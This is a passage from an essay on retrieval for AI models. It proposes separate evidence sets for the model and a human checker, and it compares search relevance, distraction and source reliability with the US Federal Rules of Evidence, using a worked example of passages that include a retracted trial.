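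**Separate sets for the model and the checker.** The model gets the passages that most improve its answer, while the checker gets those that best help a person judge that answer, in this case the claim, the regulator's verdict and the retraction. One search may also find a passage that the other misses. If each search had a 20 per cent chance of missing P3 and the misses were independent, both would miss it only 4 per cent of the time. The true figure would be higher because both searches use the same collection.

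The system has to label the two sets, or the checker may assume that the model used the checker's evidence. A more serious concern is that the company chooses the checker's passages and gains if the checker is satisfied. The company could address this by publishing its selection rule, which might be that the checker always sees the best passage for the answer, the best one against it, and any notice that corrects either passage. The display should also state how much evidence is on each side, for example that three of 15 trials found a benefit.

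### How courts separate the criteria

Courts faced a similar problem long before search engines. A judge screens the evidence a jury hears, and has to consider whether it bears on the case, whether it will mislead the jury, and whether its source deserves trust. American federal courts treat these as separate tests, and three rules in the House Judiciary Committee's official printing of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025) match criteria for search fairly well.

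| Rule | What the judge decides | Nearest criterion in search |
|---|---|---|
| 401 | Whether the evidence makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable | Evidential relevance |
| 403 | Whether the danger of misleading the jury, wasting time or needless repetition substantially outweighs the value of the evidence | Distracting effect, copies |
| 702 | Whether an expert's opinion more likely than not rests on enough data and reliable methods, properly applied | Source reliability |

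If lawyers offered all six passages in a lawsuit over the seller's advertising, P2, P3, P4 and P6 would easily meet Rule 401's low standard for relevance. P1 might not, because it favours neither answer. P5 would matter only if someone showed that P2 relies on the retracted trial. Rule 104(b) covers this situation by letting a judge admit evidence on the condition that a party later proves the fact that makes it relevant. The equivalent for a search system would be to hold a retraction notice in reserve until it finds a passage that cites the trial, but few systems do this.

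A judge would probably exclude P4 under Rule 403 as needless repetition. The rule allows a judge to exclude relevant evidence only when its dangers *substantially* outweigh its value, so the jury hears the evidence in doubtful cases. Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses. According to Crushendo's study guide *Federal Rules of Evidence*, the expert must be qualified, and the testimony must be reliable and relevant. If P2's author testified as an expert and relied on a fabricated trial, the judge should exclude the opinion. The judge would probably admit the opinion of an expert from the regulator who had reviewed every trial.

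Because the tests are separate, a judge who excludes evidence has to say what is wrong with it. A single ranking score can't show whether a passage ranked low because it was off topic, misleading or unreliable. The rules also protect context. If one side introduces part of a statement, Rule 106 lets the other side require any further part that the jury should in fairness consider with it. A search system that cuts documents into passages could similarly fetch the neighbouring sentences, so that it doesn't quote what the regulator said about the early trials without what it said about the later ones.

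The comparison has limits. A judge rules on a few hundred items that the parties have brought and can admit them by default. A search system that fills three places from millions of passages must exclude almost everything, so "admit unless the danger substantially outweighs the value" gives it no way to choose. The rule against hearsay, which keeps out statements made outside court when a party offers them to prove what they assert, would also exclude most web pages. P3 might qualify under an exception for public records, but applying the rule to search would leave an assistant with very little to read. Some exclusions in court protect fairness or privacy rather than accuracy. An assistant can also answer that nobody knows, whereas a court must decide for one side even when there is little evidence.

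Above all, a court case has an opposing lawyer. Rule 702 screens only experts, and the rules leave the reliability of other witnesses largely to cross-examination. The opposing lawyer has every reason to look up the study in P2, find the retraction and question the witness about it. A search system has no one in that role unless a designer adds one, such as a second agent rewarded for finding passages that lower the probability of the first agent's answer. That agent would probably find P5. It would also have a reason to pick the most extreme evidence it could find, as the advocates in Cao and Sun's example do, so the model would still need to know how typical that evidence was.
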